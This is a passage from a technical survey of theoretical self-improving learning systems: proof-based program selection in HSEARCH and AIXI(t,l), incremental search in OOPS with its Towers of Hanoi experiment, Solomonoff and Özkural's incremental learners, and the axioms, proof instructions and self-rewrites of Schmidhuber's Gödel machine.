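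The derivation assumes that the search stops when t is no larger than t_p(x). That need not be true, since the algorithm does not check a proof of length l(f) until t has reached at least 2^l(f). For a program with a 1,000-bit proof and a running time of a million steps, the claimed bound is about 10^12 steps, times a constant, but the search would not check the proof before t reached about 10^301. The total running time therefore still includes the time needed to find the proof, and the claimed bound can hold only for inputs on which the program itself runs for that long.

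### AIXI(t,l): an agent that selects programs by proof

Hutter had already used proofs to select programs in his design for a reward-seeking agent. In 2000 he proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment compatible with its experience. AIXI weights an environment by 2^(−l) if the program that describes it has l bits, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. No program can carry out this calculation exactly. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the report that introduced AIXI, therefore also outlines a version that limits programs to length l and running time t per step. This version runs all of them and uses the best output.

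The agent needs a way to compare programs to find the best output. Ideally, it would compare them by their expected future reward under AIXI's weights, but that is also uncomputable. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) instead requires every program to output its action along with a rating, which is an estimate of the program's expected future reward. Since a program could give itself any rating, the agent uses only programs with a proof that their rating never exceeds the true value, whatever has happened so far.

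Such proofs are possible even though the true value is uncomputable, because a program can approach the best achievable value from below. If rewards are never negative, a sum over only some of the possible environments is always an underestimate, and adding environments and calculating for longer brings it closer to the true value.

The agent begins with a setup phase:

1. It generates all bit strings of length L and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never overrates itself.
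2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. It puts a time limit on the rest. If a program has no answer after t steps, its rating for that cycle is 0 and its action is arbitrary.

After the setup, the agent runs all the remaining programs in every cycle, takes the action with the highest rating, and receives the next observation and reward. Suppose that one program outputs "left" with a rating of 5, another outputs "right" with a rating of 8, and a third runs out of time. The agent goes right. The proof guarantees that the second program's expected reward is at least 8. The first program's expected reward could still be higher, even 20, because its rating of 5 is only a lower bound.

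Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXI(t,l) states that, in every cycle and after every possible history, the agent's rating is at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a proof within the limit L. A program's good actions do not count in this comparison if it cannot show in time that they are good, or if its proof is too long or does not exist.

The agent may also switch programs from one cycle to the next. Hutter points out that this is a problem because each program must be able to continue a strategy that another began. In chess, for instance, changing players is easy between games but usually hard halfway through one.

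Hutter estimates that the setup takes on the order of L² · 2^L steps, since there are 2^L strings and checking each one takes about L² steps. Schmidhuber gives L · 2^L. For L = 1,000, that is about 10^307 or 10^304 steps, so the setup is infeasible by either estimate. All of it happens before the agent's first action.

Each later cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With programs of up to 100 bits and 1,000 steps per program, that is about 10^33 steps for a single action. Hutter accepts that a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best. He notes that the method of HSEARCH can avoid the factor 2^l, because HSEARCH spends most of its time on one program, but it introduces an additive constant even larger than 2^l.

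### Why the proof searchers stay as they are

In HSEARCH a proof can change which program C runs, and in AIXI(t,l) it can add a program to those that choose actions. Neither design has a step that replaces the instructions for listing and checking proofs. If A generated a proof that another order of listing would reach useful proofs a thousand times faster, it would discard the proof and continue in the old order, because it checks only for statements about programs equivalent to p\*.

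HSEARCH cannot get around this by finding an improved copy of itself among the candidates for p. A copy that accepts all proofs in the same formal system has no correctness proof in that system, by van Emde Boas's argument, so A would never add it to the list. A copy that relied on a weaker system might qualify, but C would run it only to compute the output for x, and A would remain unchanged.

The optimality theorem for HSEARCH also depends on the fixed division of time among its processes. The theorem treats the time spent on proof search as a constant, and HSEARCH does nothing to reduce it. Schmidhuber says the resulting slowdowns are typically far greater than 10^1000. He also objects that HSEARCH proves more than it needs to. For example, to factor one integer, it looks for a program that provably factors every integer. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite its own proof searcher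 and has to prove only what is relevant to its goal.

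## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver: reusing earlier solutions

Levin search starts afresh on every task. If it takes three days to find a program for one maze, it takes about three days again for a maze that differs by a single wall. This waste doesn't show up in O() notation, because experience can only reduce the constant factors that the notation omits. Adaptive Levin search learns from success, but its changes to the prior can slow down the next search.

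Schmidhuber designed OOPS to avoid that risk. OOPS stores each successful program and starts each new search with the same prior. Later programs can use the stored ones if this solves the new task sooner.

### How OOPS divides its time

OOPS writes its programs into a row of numbered memory cells. After solving a task, it freezes the cells that hold the successful program, so that no later program can overwrite them. If the aim is a single program that solves all the tasks so far, OOPS handles task n as follows:

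1. It sets a time limit T of 2 steps.
2. It spends up to T/2 on the latest successful program and its continuations, which it tests only on task n.
3. It spends up to T/2 on fresh programs, which begin in the first free cell. It tests these on all tasks from 1 to n.
4. If it has found a solution, it freezes the new code and goes on to the next task. Otherwise it doubles T and returns to step 2.

OOPS does not need to test continuations on the earlier tasks. It adds an instruction only when execution runs past the end of the existing code. The frozen program finished tasks 1 to n − 1 without running past its end, so any instructions added for task n would never run on those tasks.

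New programs can call a frozen program, or copy it into writable memory, edit the copy and run the result. Calling a frozen program of 200 instructions may take only three or four new instructions, so the search can reuse the program far sooner than it could find all 200 again.

For some task sequences, only the latest task matters. In a search for ever shorter routes, for example, each task is to beat the best route so far. In such cases, OOPS tests fresh programs only on the latest task.

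### Programs that change the search

A program's opening instructions can change the probabilities of the instructions that come after them. For example, the instruction boostq raises the probability of every instruction that occurs in a chosen frozen program. The change lasts only while OOPS is testing programs with that opening.

OOPS must also spend time finding such an opening. Suppose the opening has probability a and raises the probability of the remaining instructions from b to c. The whole program then has probability a · c, so the opening speeds up the search only if a · c is greater than b. OOPS tests such openings along with everything else, so it does not need a separate method for learning how to search.

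### Restoring memory

In theory, Levin search can give every program its own unlimited memory. A real computer has to reuse the same memory for billions of programs, so OOPS must undo the effects of each test before starting the next.

OOPS explores programs as a tree, where each branch adds one instruction. Before a program changes a memory cell, OOPS saves the old value. If the program makes an error, or its running time exceeds its probability times the time limit, OOPS restores the changed cells and tries a different last instruction. Programs that begin with the same instructions share one run of those instructions.

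The time limit keeps the search from following one branch forever. With 73 equally likely instructions and a million steps to divide among programs, a one-instruction program may run for about 13,700 steps, a two-instruction program for about 188, and a three-instruction program for fewer than 3. The search therefore doesn't try longer programs until the limit has grown.

### The guarantee

Suppose that a program p solves the current tasks in k steps and has probability P(p), given the frozen code. A bias-optimal searcher would need at most k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS needs at most about 8k/P(p), which makes it 8-bias-optimal. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2:

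- OOPS gives half its time to continuations of the latest program and half to fresh programs.
- It does not know the right time limit in advance, so it has to keep doubling T.
- Restoring memory takes at most as long as the changes themselves.

The factor for doubling is slightly too low. As in plain Levin search, doubling can slow the search by a factor of 4, for a total slowdown of up to 16. Schmidhuber expects a slowdown below 100 on real computers, once the overhead of measuring time and switching tasks is included.

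The guarantee holds for every task in the sequence because freezing code does not lower the probability of any program that could already run. If the old solutions are useless, OOPS is slower than plain Levin search by only a small constant factor. If a short program p can solve the new task by calling or editing old code, its probability P(p) is much higher than that of a program written from scratch, and the search is faster by about the same ratio.

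How often earlier solutions help depends on the tasks. They would rarely help with randomly chosen tasks, because most pairs of long bit strings share nothing that would help to compute one from the other. Schmidhuber replies that people seldom set random tasks, and that teachers in particular choose sequences of tasks with similar solutions. A drawback of a growing store is that programs need more instructions to compute the address of the right piece of old code.

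### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion.

Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes impractical, but a short program can generate the solution. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Schmidhuber reports that earlier learning systems had solved the puzzle with at most 5 disks, and that planning programs tended to fail above 15.

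The programming language was similar to FORTH, a compact language whose instructions take their inputs from a stack and leave their results there. With 71 instructions, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than 3 disks within a week on a personal computer.

Schmidhuber therefore trained it on an easier problem first. Given a number n, the program had to write n ones followed by n twos, such as 111222 for n = 3. He added one instruction that writes a 1 and another that writes a 2, bringing the total to 73 instructions. The solver received 30 tasks of this kind, followed by 30 Hanoi tasks. The computer ran one to two million steps a second.

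| Tasks | Total steps when solved | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 (under a second) | First program |
| n = 2 | 10 million (10 seconds) | Continuation |
| n = 3 | 100 million (a minute) | Continuation |
| n = 4 | 2.85 billion (under an hour) | Continuation |
| n = 5 | 3 billion (a few minutes later) | Continuation |
| n = 6 | 30.7 billion (0.3 days) | Fresh recursive program |
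| n = 7 to 30 | 20 milliseconds later | Same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | Under a millisecond later | One instruction |
| 2 disks | 260 billion (over a day) | Fresh program |
| 3 disks | 541 billion (about 3 days) | Fresh recursive program |
| 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion (about 4 days) | Same program |

By n = 5, the program for ones and twos had grown long through repeated extensions. At n = 6, finding a new program and testing it on all six tasks was quicker than extending the old one again. The new program had only five instructions: defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp.

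OOPS tested about 94 billion program beginnings in total. It ran about a fifth of its 679 billion steps after finding the final Hanoi program, because the solutions are so long. Running that program for 30 disks took 33 billion steps.

OOPS tested the program only up to 30 disks. Schmidhuber's analysis of the code shows that it works for any number. In the introduction to *The New AI* (2003), he describes OOPS as the first general system to learn such a universal solver.

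### How the Hanoi program works

The program is

c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp

Its last seven instructions solve the puzzle. They build a procedure whose inputs are the numbers of the source peg, the spare peg and the destination peg, along with the number of disks:

- defnp begins the procedure. If the number of disks is 0, the procedure returns. Otherwise it lowers the number by 1.
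- c4 puts the number 4 into the procedure, where it stands for the instruction that swaps the spare peg and the destination.
- calltp makes the procedure call itself.
- c3 inserts the instruction that moves a disk from the source to the destination.
- c5 inserts the instruction that swaps the source and the spare peg.
- The second calltp makes the procedure call itself again.
- endnp completes the procedure and runs it.

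(The paper numbers the three Hanoi instructions inconsistently. The numbers here are those in its appendix, with which the program works.)

Each call gets its own copy of the peg numbers, so a swap affects only the next call. To move two disks from peg 1 to peg 3, the procedure moves the small disk to peg 2, the large disk to peg 3, and then the small disk to peg 3.

The first three instructions prepare the search for the other seven. The instruction c3 puts a 3 on the stack, dec lowers it to 2, and boostq raises the probabilities of all instructions in the second frozen program. That program is the recursive solution for ones and twos, which contains defnp, calltp and endnp. The Hanoi program needs all three and uses calltp twice.

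The gain follows from the probabilities. At the start of the Hanoi tasks, c3, dec and boostq each had a probability of 74/511, or about 14%, so the three together had a probability of about 0.003. After them, each of the seven remaining instructions had a probability of 74/876, or about 8%. All ten together therefore had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11).

Without the opening, defnp, calltp and endnp would each have had a probability of 1/511, and the seven Hanoi instructions would have had a combined probability of 4.5 × 10^(−14). The opening made a solution about 2,000 times more likely. Schmidhuber estimates that it sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, from several years to a few days. He calculated this from the probabilities and did not run the longer search.

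### How much help came from the designer

Schmidhuber lists several ways he prepared the system for these tasks. He gave the five task-specific instructions the numbers 1 to 5, which short programs can easily produce. He raised the probabilities of c1 and c2 for the first set of tasks, and of c3, c4 and c5 for the second. He also raised the probabilities of boostq, dec and by2 (which doubles a number). During the Hanoi tasks, c3, c4, c5, boostq, dec and by2 had a combined probability of about 87%, leaving 13% for the other 67 instructions.

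The raised probabilities explain why the program makes a 2 by subtracting 1 from 3. An instruction for 2 was available, but by then its probability was only about 0.2%, compared with 2% for c3 followed by dec.

Without these adjustments, the earlier solution would not have helped in this way. If all 73 instructions had been equally likely, the three-instruction opening would have had a probability of 1 in 389,017 and would have made the remaining seven instructions only about 107 times more likely. Even with the shorter opening c2 boostq, which would have had a probability of 1 in 5,329, the whole program would have been harder to find than the seven Hanoi instructions on their own.

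The language and the puzzle's representation also contained useful knowledge. The designer had written defnp, calltp and endnp to build procedures that call themselves on smaller problems, and both final programs have this form. He supplied the numbers of the pegs and disks as inputs, along with instructions for moving a disk and for the two swaps.

Schmidhuber estimates that with only the instructions in the Hanoi part, the system could have solved the 10-disk puzzle in under an hour without the training tasks. He says the experiment was meant to illustrate how OOPS works, not to find the best prior for the puzzle.

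### What OOPS cannot do

Someone has to choose the sequence of training tasks for OOPS, because it does not invent its own. Given only the Hanoi puzzle, it does not first train on the ones-and-twos task, and it freezes no program until it has solved the puzzle. A bad sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

The guarantee for OOPS also applies only where OOPS can reset the environment after each test. OOPS can return a simulated robot arm to an earlier position, but if a real arm knocks over a glass, OOPS may be unable to undo that.

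OOPS is also limited because it does not predict future tasks from past ones. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^n francs. The left box is better for the first nine trials, so a searcher that looks for the best policy so far will choose it again in the tenth and get 1,000 francs instead of 1,024. A learner that had recognised the pattern would switch to the right box for the tenth trial.

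For such cases, Schmidhuber outlines how to combine two OOPS systems. One searches for programs that predict the environment, and the other uses the best predictor so far to search for actions with a high predicted reward. He leaves open whether this combination is close to bias-optimal.

### Solomonoff's incremental learner

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of prediction by short programs, had been working on a similar machine since the 1980s. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he says his work partly inspired OOPS. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed OOPS, both presented their systems in December 2002 at *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search*, a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

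Solomonoff's machine, described in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, also uses Levin search on a sequence of problems, but it updates the prior after each one. The prior comes from a grammar, a set of rules for building programs, with a probability for each choice. After solving a problem, the machine compresses all its solutions so far and uses the patterns it finds to decide which programs to try first on the next problem. If these patterns halve the length of a new solution's code, the solution's probability rises to the square root of its old value. A probability of 10^(−12) would become 10^(−6), and Levin search would find the program a million times sooner.

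Solomonoff also wants the machine to learn when each piece of code is useful. He criticises OOPS for predicting instructions only by how often they have occurred, regardless of context, which is roughly how boostq works. But an OOPS program can contain instructions that set probabilities according to context, if the search finds them. Solomonoff would build this ability into the update.

The computer scientist Eray Özkural implemented part of the design. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) uses the programming language Scheme and proposes four ways of updating the grammar. (He posted the paper in 2017, but its latest reference is from 2009.) He had implemented two of them. One moves the probability of each grammar rule a fifth of the way towards its frequency in the solutions so far, and the other adds complete solutions to the grammar so that later programs can call them.

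The system learned to square a number in 25,806 trials. It then found the fourth power in 25,056 trials by calling the squaring program twice. The logical function "nand" took 8.4 million trials, and the next problem, the related function "nor", took about 428,000. The last problem was the factorial function, which multiplies all whole numbers from 1 to n. The search matched the first four examples but spent more than a day on the fifth, so Özkural stopped it. According to *Gigamachine*, the system had little chance of rewriting itself, a step Solomonoff planned for a second phase.

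In *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, Özkural (2011) describes a later version with all four updates, which he ran on 144 processor cores. On a sequence of six problems, the updates reduced the total time from 7,150 to 245 seconds, a speedup of about 29 times. On an easier sequence of three problems, they made the search less than twice as fast. The longer sequence did not include the factorial function. Its hardest problems were logical functions and the fourth power, and the solution for the fourth power again called the squaring program.

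Unlike OOPS, Özkural's systems keep the changed probabilities for all later tasks, so an update can slow later searches, as in adaptive Levin search. In Gigamachine, one update can reduce the probability of an unused rule by a fifth. A program that depends on ten such choices falls to about 11% of its earlier probability, and the search takes about nine times as long to reach it. Özkural correctly argues that Levin search keeps its optimal order of running time as long as the grammar can still express every program, but this does not limit the constant factors.

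## The Gödel machine: how a proof leads to a rewrite

In a Gödel machine, a proof can lead to a rewrite of all the software, including the proof searcher, whereas in HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) it can only add a program to the set the system may run. A Gödel machine's proofs are about what its memory will contain and how much reward will follow, so the design begins with an exact description of that memory.

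### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber treats the entire memory as one string of bits, the state s, which holds the programs, their data and the processor's registers. The machine has a single life of T time steps and carries out one elementary operation per step. A function F, built into the hardware, produces each new state from the previous state and the previous state of the environment, Env:

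s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Four parts of s have names of their own:

- *time* is the clock, a binary number that starts at 1. The hardware raises it by one at every step.
- *x* holds the latest input from the environment. It changes only after a program has requested new input.
- *y* holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot.
- *p* is the software. The initial software, p(1), consists of a solver e(1), which acts on the environment, and a proof searcher, which includes the axioms.

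The solver can be any existing method, such as Q-learning, and need not be a good one. It shares the processor's time with the proof searcher. Schmidhuber (2009) writes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the hardware could be a recurrent neural network, whose activity feeds back into itself, instead of a conventional computer. In that case, p would be a pattern of activity in the network.

The searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. They use a separate part of memory with a scratch area, the current proof, and a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out a rewrite. A single bit, the switchbit, records whether the machine has decided to run switchprog. The two kinds of program have very different permissions:

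| Part of memory | Can a proof technique change it? | Can switchprog change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and inputs x | No | No |
| Software p and outputs y | No | Yes |
| Scratch area | Yes | Yes |
| Proof and switchprog | Only through special instructions | Yes |
| Switchbit | Only through the instruction check | Yes |

Proof techniques can read all of s, including the code of the searcher that runs them.

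The machine aims to maximise its utility u, typically the expected value of r(time) + … + r(T), the sum of its rewards from now to the end of its life. Ordinary computing problems also fit this form. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The designer can have the machine try to settle it by offering a single reward of 1/t for a proof or disproof completed at time t. For a route-planning problem with a time limit, the reward could be 1 divided by the length of the best route found by time T.

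An earlier version of the formula, which Schmidhuber published in 2005, ends the sum at the machine's expected lifetime instead of its actual lifetime. Suppose the machine earns 1 per step and will live for either 10 or 30 more steps, with equal probability. The sum over its actual lifetime has an expected value of 20. If the sum stops at the expected lifetime of 20 steps, the expected value is only 15, because the formula leaves out everything the machine earns after step 20.

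### What the axioms describe

The axiom system A contains six kinds of axiom:

1. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes s from one step to the next.
2. Reward and cost axioms assign values to certain inputs, such as the signal that a robot has hit an obstacle. They also give the cost of each instruction and each output.
3. Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs.
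4. Uncertainty and string axioms supply the usual mathematics of probability, arithmetic and calculus, along with rules for handling strings of bits.
5. Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at time 1, including p(1).
6. Utility axioms define u.

Here is one of Schmidhuber's reward axioms, in which s_17:18(t) stands for bits 17 and 18 of the state at time t, and R(t1, t2) for the total reward between times t1 and t2:

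∀t1 ∀t2: [t1 < t2 ∧ t1 ≥ 1 ∧ t2 ≤ T ∧ s_17:18(t2) = '11'] → R(t1, t2) = R(t1, t2 − 1) + 3

In words, whenever bits 17 and 18 are both 1, the total reward goes up by 3. The example assumes that only external inputs can change these two bits. Otherwise, a program could set both to 1 itself and collect the reward.

The environment axioms can be weak or strong. A weak version requires only that some computable probability distribution governs the environment. A stronger one adds that environments are less likely the longer they take to compute, or that each input reveals the environment's full state. The strongest version specifies exactly what will happen. Stronger axioms allow more proofs about future rewards but are more likely to be false.

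Combining the different kinds of axiom gives theorems about uncertain events. Such a theorem follows with certainty from the axioms, but it gives only the probability of the event. Schmidhuber's example concerns a machine with more than 15,597 steps left in its lifetime. If certain bits of its memory read 01011 and certain input bits read 00000, then at some point in the next 15,597 steps another group of input bits will read 011011 with a probability above 99.8%.

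A rewrite does not make the initial-state axioms false, because they describe only time 1. If the machine replaces its solver at time 5,000, it is still true that the old solver was in memory at time 1. To reason about its new code, the machine can work out what has changed since time 1 or read its current memory.

### Six instructions for writing proofs

Schmidhuber suggests writing proof techniques in a variant of the logic programming language Prolog or in the FORTH-like language of OOPS. Besides ordinary instructions for calculating and defining functions, the language has six special ones:

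- get-axiom(n) adds the n-th axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the k-th inference rule to lines m and n of the proof and adds the result.
- delete-theorem(m) removes line m to free memory. Later steps can no longer use that line.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
- check() tests whether the last line of the proof justifies running switchprog and, if so, starts the switch.
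- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the machine's memory and adds a theorem that states what they contained.

Every proof technique starts with an empty proof. Only get-axiom, apply-rule and state2theorem can add a line, and each adds only an axiom, a valid inference or a correct observation. If a technique tries to apply a rule to lines that do not fit it, the searcher stops that technique. The proof therefore never contains an invalid line, however badly the technique is written. (A valid line can still be false if one of the axioms is false.)

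A Gödel machine can therefore check a finished proof by looking only at the last line, since the instructions have already ensured that every line follows correctly. HSEARCH, by contrast, generates arbitrary strings, most of which are not proofs, and has to check each one line by line. A Gödel machine can also delete lines safely. The remaining lines may no longer form a complete proof, but each was correctly derived when the technique added it.

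Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a short 2005 version of the design, lists only five instructions. Without delete-theorem, available memory limits the length of a proof.

### Turning observations into theorems

The machine could derive its current memory contents from the initial state, the hardware axioms and its inputs, but this would require at least one inference for every step since time 1. Reading the memory is much faster, and it is the only way to bring in new information from the environment, which the axioms cannot contain in advance. The instruction state2theorem therefore adds an observation as a theorem without further proof.

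For example, a technique might call state2theorem(6, 9) at time 7,770,000 and receive the theorem

s_6:9(7775555) = '1001'

The theorem states that bits 6 to 9 are 1001 at time 7,775,555. This time is 5,555 steps after the call because the instruction must first make some checks and read the clock, which keeps changing. Without a time label, the theorem would become false as soon as one of the bits changed.

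The same instruction lets a technique run a program in the scratch area and use its output, which is sometimes faster than proving what the output will be.

However, some parts of memory change while the machine reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes with every instruction the reading program executes. A theorem about such a value could be wrong and might even contradict other theorems. Before reading, state2theorem therefore checks whether its own remaining steps could change the bits it is about to read. If so, it adds nothing to the proof.

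Two methods partly solve this problem. The hardware can regularly copy fast-changing values to a reserved area, where a variant of state2theorem can read recent copies. A technique can also deduce some values from the code without reading them. Other values may remain inaccessible. Schmidhuber compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since in both cases measuring something changes it.

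A technique can write the text of any statement into its scratch area, but it cannot use state2theorem to add a false claim to a proof. The resulting theorem establishes only that those bits were there at a certain time, not that the statement is true.

### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem:

u(s_on, Env(t1)) > u(s_off, Env(t1))

Here s_on is the state s(t1) with the switchbit set to 1, so the machine runs switchprog. The state s_off is identical except that the switchbit is 0, so the machine keeps its present software and continues to search for proofs. The theorem therefore means that switching at time t1 has a higher expected utility than not switching.

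The right-hand side includes any rewrite that the present software might make later. A switchprog that improves on the current solver can therefore still fail the test if waiting for a better one has a higher expected utility. (Schmidhuber's optimality theorem builds on this comparison.)

The formula does not mention switchprog by name because switchprog is part of s(t1). The theorem is therefore about whatever switchprog contains at time t1, and its proof has to account for any replacement of the program before then. If the axioms are true, a technique cannot prove the theorem for a good program and then put a bad one in its place.

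A technique only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without knowing how much utility it adds.

The time t1 is a deadline. When a technique calls check(), the instruction first tests whether the last line has the form of a target theorem. It then tests whether enough time remains before t1 to set the switchbit. If not, it stops without changing anything. Otherwise, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t1, and transfers control to switchprog.

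The machine waits until t1 because a proof about switching then might not hold for switching earlier or later, when the inputs and the remaining lifetime are different. No other instruction can run switchprog, and Schmidhuber notes that it is normally unused in memory while proof techniques rewrite it.

### One rewrite, step by step

Useful proofs can be short in simple environments. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial solver is AIXI(t,l), which does nothing useful during its long setup phase. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should interrupt the setup and start pressing the lever.

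To illustrate the rewrite with invented numbers, suppose the machine lives for 10 million steps. It earns 1 at each step when its output y is 1, the most it can earn in a step. The setup would take longer than the machine's life, and y stays at 0 throughout it.

1. At time 5,000,000, the searcher starts a proof technique w with an empty proof and an empty scratch area.
2. The technique writes a short program that sets y to 1 and shuts down all other software, which takes 10 steps. It uses set-switchprog to copy this program into switchprog.
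3. Using get-axiom, it adds axioms about the rewards, the hardware and the initial software to the proof. Using state2theorem, it adds the present contents of switchprog.
4. It chooses the deadline t1 = 5,200,000, after which 4.8 million steps remain. With apply-rule, it derives that switching at t1 earns 4,799,990, since only the first 10 steps are unpaid.
5. It then derives a limit on what the machine can earn without switching. In that case y stays at 0 at least until the searcher has proved another target theorem, which we can suppose takes 1,000 steps or more. The machine therefore earns at most 4,799,000.
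6. The target theorem follows from these two results and becomes the last line of the proof. At time 5,150,000, w calls check().
7. The instruction finds that 50,000 steps are enough, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed 5,200,000, and starts switchprog.

Step 5 covers all the programs that the searcher could find later, without examining any of them. None of them can start soon enough to do better. In a more complex environment, a later program might earn more per step, and the technique would have to prove that waiting for it is not worthwhile.

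The technique has to set t1 before the exact time needed for the proof is known. If w had reached the last line at time 5,199,999, check() would have stopped, and w would have needed a new proof with a later deadline. A very late deadline is safer but wastes time, and in this example each step of delay reduces the reward by one unit.

### BIOPS, the first proof searcher

Schmidhuber's initial searcher, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), applies Levin search to proof techniques, with a prior probability P(w) for each technique w. If the language has K instructions, P(w) can be K^(−l), where l is the number of instructions in w. As in any Levin search, w may run for at most 2^i · P(w) steps in phase i. After each run, BIOPS undoes the changes w made to the scratch area.

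The phases continue until some technique calls check() with a valid target theorem while enough time remains before the deadline. Control then passes to switchprog, which interrupts BIOPS, and switchprog may even delete it.

Searching through techniques can be much faster than HSEARCH's method of listing proofs by length. A proof about a program that repeats the same operation a million times might have millions of lines, but a technique of a few instructions can write them in a loop. BIOPS can find this technique early because its prior depends only on the technique's length. Writing a longer proof still takes more time, but the search time grows in proportion to the proof's length, not exponentially. This advantage disappears if a long proof has no pattern that a short technique could use.

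In ordinary Levin search, a program always does the same thing when it restarts, except that it may run for longer. In BIOPS, the same technique can write different proofs at different times, because it can read the inputs, the clock and other changing parts of memory. A technique that failed in one phase may succeed in the next because a new input has arrived, or fail where it would have succeeded earlier. A technique that always wrote the same deadline t1 would be useless once that time had passed, so a reliable technique has to read the clock and set a new t1 on every run.

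Theorem 5.1 in Schmidhuber's paper bounds the search time. If some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to write a proof of difficulty k, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs O(f(k)) steps to find a proof. The constant factor is 1/P(w), apart from small factors for repeated phases and for undoing changes. It does not depend on k, so BIOPS has the same order of running time as w.

For example, suppose the language has 64 instructions and a technique has four instructions and takes 10,000 steps. Its probability is 1 in 16.8 million. At a billion steps a second, BIOPS then needs at most about 11 minutes, including the factor of 4 for the phases but not the time for undoing changes. If the technique has ten instructions instead, the limit is about 1.5 million years.

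The theorem concerns the time needed to find a proof that some technique can write. It does not guarantee that such a technique exists, and its condition that w works equally well at any time excludes techniques that depend on a particular input. A designer could also start the machine with a proof searcher other than BIOPS.

OOPS can speed up later proof searches if BIOPS is still in place after the first rewrite. Switchprog must therefore leave the initial software p(1) unchanged, for instance by changing only data stored outside p, then reset the switchbit and return control to BIOPS. BIOPS then freezes the successful proof technique and treats finding the next proof as a new OOPS task, so later techniques can extend, call or edit the frozen code.

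### What a rewrite can change

The simplest rewrites leave the proof searcher unchanged and might alter only its share of time or replace only the solver. For instance, the machine might prove that the solver should run experiments to learn more about the environment. The proof concerns expected reward, so an experiment can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing useful.

Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that has no food in its fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. It can rewrite its plans just enough to leave now and decide on the details later. In this example he uses a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ instead of >, which also allows rewrites that are only as good as continuing without them.

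The machine can also change how it searches for proofs, for example by speeding up a subroutine or altering the prior so that more promising techniques run first. Schmidhuber expects such partial changes to be more common than the removal of the whole searcher, but he says that removal can also be optimal. If the best behaviour is to repeat one simple action forever, as with the lever, the searcher only wastes time, and the machine may delete it.

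The machine can shorten proofs by changing its axioms. If many proofs repeat the same 500 steps to reach a theorem, the machine can add that theorem to its axioms and fetch it with a single instruction. This does not let it prove anything new, since the theorem already followed from the old axioms.

The machine can also change its utility function and target theorem, but only if it proves that the change has higher utility according to the current utility function. A new function that assigned huge rewards for nothing would not pass this test merely because those rewards were higher.

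A rewrite can lead to better hardware. Schmidhuber's example is a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that spends the first 10 building a faster computer. If it receives no reward during those 10 years, its total lifetime reward is still higher than it would have been without the new computer, provided the computer raises its yearly reward by more than a ninth.

Only the target theorem protects the software in this design. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even the text of the axioms is in memory that the machine can rewrite. They argue that something outside the program has to enforce any rule that must never change, for instance hardware that the program cannot alter.

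A program cannot safely overwrite the instruction that is currently running with arbitrary content. To replace itself without crashing, it stores the new code as data, passes control to it, and only then overwrites the old code. A Gödel machine follows the same order. Its switchprog is stored outside p and overwrites p only after check() starts it.

Zhang and colleagues then construct a program that reads its own source, simulates itself and modifies itself. They prove that it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine if it uses the same axioms and utility function. The result follows largely from the construction, because they first replace the program's own evaluation and modification steps with the Gödel machine's proof check and proof search.

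*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats both switchprog and the proof searcher as data that can be changed. If a program with certain resources can carry out the proof search, the rewrites and the exchanges with the environment, a fixed program with the same resources can simulate the whole process. A rewrite can therefore make a Gödel machine faster or better at its task, but it cannot enable the machine to solve a problem that no program with those resources can solve.

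### How the machine differs from HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l)

All three systems act on proofs, but they prove different things and use the results differently:

| | HSEARCH | AIXI(t,l) | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof must show | A program is correct and meets its time bound on every input | A program never overrates its future reward | Switching at t1 has a higher utility than continuing |
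| What the proof leads to | The program may compute the output | The program may compete to choose actions | Switchprog runs and may rewrite the software |
| When the search takes place | During the computation | Before the first action | While the solver acts |
| What the system aims for | The correct output | Expected reward | Any utility that the designer can define formally |
| Can the proof searcher change? | No | No | Yes |

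The Gödel machine is more flexible than AIXI(t,l) because its utility function can be chosen. Schmidhuber adds that, unlike AIXI(t,l), it does not require a probability distribution over environments that a program can enumerate.

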